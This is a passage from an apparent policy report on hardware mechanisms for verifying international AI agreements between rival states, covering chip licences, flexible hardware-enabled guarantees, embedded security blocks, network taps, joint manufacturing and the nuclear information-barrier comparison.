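The UK's 2018 decision is the only one of these that clearly followed from technical evidence, and that evidence counted against the vendor. Good results had much less influence. Huawei's eight matched builds did not bring it back into British 5G networks, because the government still worried about what China might order Huawei to do later, which no examination of existing hardware can settle.

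Technical evidence probably influences a government more when it does not already consider the supplier's home country an opponent. A European ministry choosing between two American accelerators could reasonably prefer the one with a certificate and a published firmware review. Similar documents would do little to persuade a Chinese ministry considering an American accelerator, or an American agency considering a Huawei chip.

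A cap on a supplier's share, like the UK's 35%, is the most useful alternative to evidence that hardware is secure, but it requires other suppliers. British operators could turn to Nokia and Ericsson, both European. A European buyer of advanced AI accelerators can split its purchases between Nvidia, AMD and Google, which protects it against a mistake by any one of them. But all three are American, so this does not protect it against a US government order to all of them.

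## Proposals for assurance between rival states

States that sign an agreement on AI each have to believe reports about chips that the other side designed, made or holds. They can't switch to another supplier, as a buyer who distrusts one sometimes can. If the United States and China agreed not to train models above a certain size, Chinese inspectors would have to judge data centres in Texas full of Nvidia chips, and American inspectors data centres in Guizhou full of Huawei chips.

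Most security methods assume that someone in the supply chain is honest. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), a RAND working paper, points out that under an international AI agreement, the chip designer, factory, cloud company and user may all be colluding on their government's orders. Nvidia's attestation would mean little to a Chinese inspector in Texas, since it relies on Nvidia at every step. If an Nvidia chip were in a Chinese data centre, the United States would suspect the owner of tampering with it, and China would suspect a hidden off switch, as it did with the H20.

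A certificate from one state's own certification body doesn't settle a rival's doubts about a chip. The CMVP answers to the US and Canadian governments, and China's equivalent bodies answer to the Chinese government. A state willing to break a treaty could tell its certifiers to pass a rigged chip. Even if the certifiers are honest, their certificate depends on source code and test records that the other side can't read. They have also mainly checked that the chip protects its owner's secrets, whereas a foreign inspector needs to know whether the chip's reports about its owner are accurate.

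### The nuclear comparison

Nuclear arms control has a smaller version of the same problem. If a state declares that a sealed container holds a plutonium warhead, inspectors can test the claim with a gamma-ray detector, because weapons-grade plutonium contains little of the isotope plutonium-240. But the full measurement could reveal how the warhead is built. Engineers therefore add an information barrier, which is electronics that compare the measurement with agreed thresholds and show the inspectors only a green or red light.

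The host must certify that this instrument leaks no secrets, for example through a hidden memory or transmitter. The inspectors must authenticate it, which means confirming that the green light comes from a real measurement and not from a hidden switch. These needs conflict because, once the instrument has measured a warhead, the host won't let the inspectors take it home for examination, since it may have stored secrets.

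Drawing lots before the measurement removes much of the conflict between the inspectors' need to examine the instrument and the host's need to protect its secrets. Suppose the two sides build ten copies of a jointly designed instrument, use one chosen by lot, and let the inspectors dismantle the other nine. If the host had rigged one copy, there would be a one in ten chance of that copy being used. If it had rigged more, the inspectors would always receive at least one rigged copy. The host protects its secrets by studying the design, shielding the room and keeping the used copy permanently.

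The United States, Russia and the International Atomic Energy Agency worked on information barriers for inspecting nuclear warheads between 1996 and 2002, and Britain and Norway later developed one together. Princeton researchers built another around a 1970s processor, partly because nobody at that time would have planted a back door in it to defeat warhead inspections. No treaty has yet used an information barrier to confirm a warhead, so even the nuclear problem, which is simpler than the one for AI hardware, has no solution tested in practice.

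Several of these practices also apply to AI chips. Inspectors should take their samples from new chips, since an owner won't hand over one that has held its best model. Limiting inspection devices to very short answers also works well. A large AI model might take up 8 trillion bits, so a device that can send only one yes-or-no answer a day would need about 22 billion years to leak the whole model.

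Other parts of the comparison with nuclear inspection fail. *Safety Features for a Centralised AGI Project* (2025) points out that nuclear inspectors can tell civilian uranium from weapons uranium by its enrichment, but computation leaves no physical trace showing whether it was allowed. Inspectors of AI hardware therefore need records made while the chips were running. A radiation detector is also separate from the warhead it measures, whereas an accelerator that signs its own attestation is reporting on itself. Finally, two states cannot afford to dismantle nine out of ten accelerators, as they can with measuring instruments.

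### Licences and reports from the chip itself

In early 2024, CNAS and RAND published proposals for chips that need a licence to keep working. The chip counts the work it does, and slows down or stops when its allowance runs out. The owner then carries a request from the chip to a licensing authority and brings back a signed reply, so the chip never has to go online. RAND also proposed limiting how many chips can exchange data at high speed, which would stop a buyer from joining many small clusters into a large one. Both organisations had US export controls in mind. To use these licences between themselves, rival states would have to agree on who signs them.

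A licence alone doesn't show what a chip has computed. Baker and colleagues describe firmware that also signs a record of each job, including the code, the data and the resulting model. An owner might delete an incriminating record, so the chip keeps a permanent count of the records it has signed, and inspectors compare that count with the number of records they receive.

For this to work, a certifier that both sides accept would have to establish that nobody can replace the firmware, read the signing key or reset the counter without leaving evidence. The firmware also has to detect models that an owner has hidden inside data that looks harmless. Baker and colleagues doubt that current or next-generation accelerators are secure enough, citing Intel's count of 55 vulnerabilities found in 2024 in its own and AMD's confidential-computing and root-of-trust technologies.

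### Flexible hardware-enabled guarantees

Flexible hardware-enabled guarantees, or flexHEGs, move the reporting to a small "guarantee processor" beside the accelerator, inside a tamper-proof enclosure. In the most secure version, all data entering or leaving the accelerator passes through this processor. The guarantee processor's design is open so that both sides can study it, while the accelerator's design can stay largely secret.

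Suppose an agreement limits the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. Accelerator A does 2,000 operations and sends its result to accelerator B, which does another 1,000 and sends its result back. If A added B's reported total of 3,000 to its own 2,000, it would count its own work twice and get 5,000. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* describes a scheme that avoids this error. Each guarantee processor keeps a separate count for every accelerator that contributed and sends the list with the data, so A can calculate the correct total of 3,000.

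*Technical Options* suggests certifying the guarantee processor through a process similar to FIPS 140-3. That would be a sensible start for testing its keys and physical defences, but FIPS laboratories don't test whether a module counts someone else's computation correctly. The rival states would need to write those tests together.

The study estimates that adapting existing seals and cameras into a tamper-evident enclosure would take 2 to 10 person-years, and designing the processor another 10 to 40. It recommends starting with the network card, which a data centre can replace without redesigning the accelerator.

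### Security blocks spread through the chip

A single guarantee processor gives an attacker one target. Petrie (2025), in *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute*, instead proposes scattering thousands of tiny security blocks among the accelerator's ordinary circuits. Each block performs an essential step, such as routing data, and stops without a current licence. To renew the licence, the block generates a random number, the licensing authority signs it, and the block checks the signature. An attacker would have to disable most of the blocks without damaging the circuits around them.

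Each block needs about 40,000 transistors, so 10,000 blocks would use 0.5% of the transistors in an H100. The blocks can work with public keys alone, which leaves no secret for an attacker to steal.

This design would be harder to certify than a flexHEG because examiners would have to study the layout of the whole accelerator to confirm that no useful computation can bypass the blocks, and then image a sample of finished chips. The main adversary Petrie considers is also a secret private project with a $1 billion budget, and he treats a hostile state as a more ambitious case. The blocks control whether a chip may run but don't report what it is doing, so they would need to be combined with another method.

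### Separate devices that both sides inspect

Inspectors who can't trust an accelerator can monitor it from outside. Baker and colleagues propose network taps, which copy a random sample of the data passing between servers, and sensors that measure quantities such as power use. Inspectors would compare these readings with what the owner declared and rerun random pieces of the declared work on a small trusted cluster. The inspecting side would supply and guard the cluster's chips, while the owner would control everything that leaves the building. This arrangement most closely matches the nuclear instrument, because each side directly guards against what it fears.

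The volume of data is a serious problem for network taps. A tap on a link carrying 100 gigabytes a second would fill a one-terabyte drive in ten seconds. Links between individual accelerators are even faster and use proprietary technology, so tapping them would require redesigned hardware.

*Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś et al., 2026) proposes tapping only the cables that connect a data centre to the outside world. A passive splitter diverts part of the light in each optical fibre, and the system records hashes of everything that passes. An auditor can later pick any stretch of traffic and require the owner to submit the original data to a secure facility for checking. The data must match the hashes. Both sides contribute to any random numbers the system needs, so neither can control the result.

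The design needs no processor that both sides trust, which avoids the hardest part of joint certification. But it doesn't observe the computation inside the building. It aims to stop the results of a secret job from leaving through the cables, so guards would still have to stop anyone from carrying them out on a drive.

| Proposal | What the other side has to verify | Estimate of readiness | Main open problem |
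|---|---|---|---|
| Licences and reports on the chip | The firmware, keys and counters | CNAS in 2024: 18 months to four years for exported chips | Recognising disguised work |
| FlexHEGs | The guarantee processor, enclosure and factory | *Technical Options*: a tamper-evident enclosure in one to three years | Checking automatically that a declared calculation took place |
| Scattered security blocks | The whole chip's layout | Petrie: suitable for the next generation of chips, with no date | Making sure no useful route avoids the blocks |
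| Taps and sensors at servers | That the devices neither spy nor give false readings | Baker and colleagues: probably easy to evade until research advances substantially | Working out from the data which job ran |
| Taps at the data centre's edge | The splitters, cables and building | Cankaya and colleagues: a demonstration would cost about as much as a small team for a few months | Blocking hidden signals, such as changes in timing |

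### Designing and making the hardware together

Most of these proposals need at least one component that both sides accept. Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, describe several ways to get one:

- Review an existing design together. Its makers hand over the documents and source code and justify each choice to the other side's experts. Open-source blocks such as Caliptra would make this easier.
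- Design a new component together. Each engineer has to explain unusual choices as they arise, so a planted weakness is harder to hide. Aarne and Petrie think this may suit the enclosure best, because mathematical proofs are less useful for physical defences than for software.
- Build the component twice. Each side makes its own processor to the same specification, and the device locks if their outputs differ. A back door in one processor is then useless unless the other has it too.
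- Let each side build the enclosures for its rival's chips. The builder then wants the enclosure to be strong. The same swap would be dangerous for guarantee processors, because the builder could plant a flaw that restricts the rival's chips.

Reviewers must then confirm that the finished chips match the agreed design. Baker and colleagues split this into comparing the silicon with the layout and comparing the layout with the original logic. Reviewers must also check that an approved security block controls the chip and isn't a decoy. If reviewers don't trust the manufacturer's firmware hashes, the two sides could simulate a correct start-up together and record the hashes themselves. The British centre that reviewed Huawei's code struggled for years to match it to the shipped software, so the two sides should agree on a repeatable build process from the start.

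Aarne and Petrie would also have staff from each bloc present in the factory at all times. Manufacturing machines would be unable to produce any design that the oversight body hadn't approved. The organisers would assign chips at random to testing laboratories and customers, so that a cheat couldn't send a rigged batch to an accomplice.

Finally, inspectors would select perhaps one device in a thousand for extensive tests. They would set off each selected device's tamper response and image some of the devices in detail. If 1,000 devices were rigged, the sample would have a 63% chance of including at least one. With ten rigged devices, the chance falls to 1%. This sampling rate is acceptable for enforcing a limit on training, since training a large model takes thousands of chips, but it is poor protection against theft, because a thief may need only one compromised device to extract a model.

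### Checks that don't rely on the chip

*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) rates on-site inspection as deployable now. But it cites an assessment that the strictest form of auditing, which combines short-notice visits, destructive tests and continuous monitoring, is not yet feasible.

Baker and colleagues add whistleblower programmes, interviews with staff and ordinary espionage. These methods work because large AI projects involve many people. OpenAI's GPT-4 paper, for example, lists 287 contributors. An interviewee with chip manufacturing experience told Baker and colleagues that changing an existing chip's design normally requires several layers of approval, so many employees would know about the change. But a government could restrict a secret project to a few loyal people, and this gets easier as AI takes over more of the research.

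An agreement can hold even if its checks are imperfect. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* includes a simple model in which an agreement can be stable if inspectors detect cheating soon enough to keep the cheater's chance of winning the race at or below 75%, the states see at least a 10% chance of catastrophe in an uncontrolled race, and winning isn't worth much more than keeping the peace. If winning is worth 1.5 times as much as keeping the peace, and losing and catastrophe are worth nothing, cheating has a value of 0.75 × 0.9 × 1.5, or about 1.01, which is roughly equal to the value of 1 for complying. The figures are assumptions, but they suggest that detecting cheating quickly may be more useful than detecting it with near-certainty but late.

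### Objections and replies

If every accelerator had the same guarantee processor, one mistake could defeat all of them, much as the flaw in Infineon's library affected many brands of device. Petrie proposes mixing several kinds of security block in each chip. This looks wise after the NSA's December 2026 advisory, because his main design uses elliptic-curve signatures with keys built permanently into the circuit. He also recommends blocks that resist quantum computers and some that use no cryptography. Baker and colleagues prefer to combine independent methods, so that external sensors and whistleblowers remain useful even if the chip has a flaw.

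A licensing system also gives whoever controls it the power to switch off another country's chips. One safeguard is to require signatures from several states before any rule can change. Another is to give every chip a basic set of rules that nobody can revoke, though a security flaw in those rules might then be impossible to fix without the owners' cooperation. FlexHEGs could also be limited to reporting on chips, without restricting their use. In the design by Petrie and colleagues, the processor sends nothing out without the owner's permission.

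Baker and colleagues propose what may be the best compromise for licensing between rivals. Designated chips belonging to the owner sign the licences, and the rival monitors all communication with those chips, so it sees every licence but can't refuse one. By contrast, the draft treaty in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) allows its governing council to disable chips remotely if the council can't verify compliance. A state with a large AI industry would probably find that much harder to accept.

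Companies and governments both have secrets that verification could expose. Chip designers don't want to publish their work, and AI companies don't want foreign devices near their models. Keeping the open component small addresses much of the designers' concern, and the jointly guarded cluster is meant to address the AI companies' concern. Baker and colleagues add that thieves have reportedly already taken much of the leading chip designs. Network taps also need unencrypted data or access to the keys, so they could make a data centre more vulnerable to theft. Aarne and Petrie argue that publishing the inspection methods is less risky than it sounds, because the states most likely to cheat would know the methods anyway.

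The most serious practical objection is how long deployment would take. *Technical Options* estimates that chips with built-in flexHEGs would need 3.7 to 7.9 years to displace older ones in leading AI development, counting from when manufacturers start work. If they started in January 2027, they would finish between late 2030 and late 2034, though the study's goal was deployment by 2027. Replacement would also be expensive. Baker and colleagues calculate that replacing 4 million H100s, only a fraction of the world's stock, would cost $120 billion at $30,000 each.

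Aarne and Petrie propose counting existing chips from manufacturers' sales records, registering them and recalling some for retrofitting. Separate devices could also help, since a data centre can add them without replacing its accelerators. But *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) warns that some of the research must be done in sequence, so it needs to start early. Baker and colleagues found only $4.1 million in grants for flexHEG research in 2024, while *Technical Options* describes a programme costing $10 million to $100 million.

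If states reached an agreement before trusted hardware existed, they would need cruder methods. *The Closing Window* (2026) suggests they could show each other every job their chips run or, as a last resort, switch the chips off and let the rival's inspectors confirm it. The draft treaty would require chips to stay off whenever other checks were inadequate. Inspectors can verify that a chip has no power without trusting its firmware, manufacturer or certificate, but the owner loses all income from running AI models on the chip while it is off.
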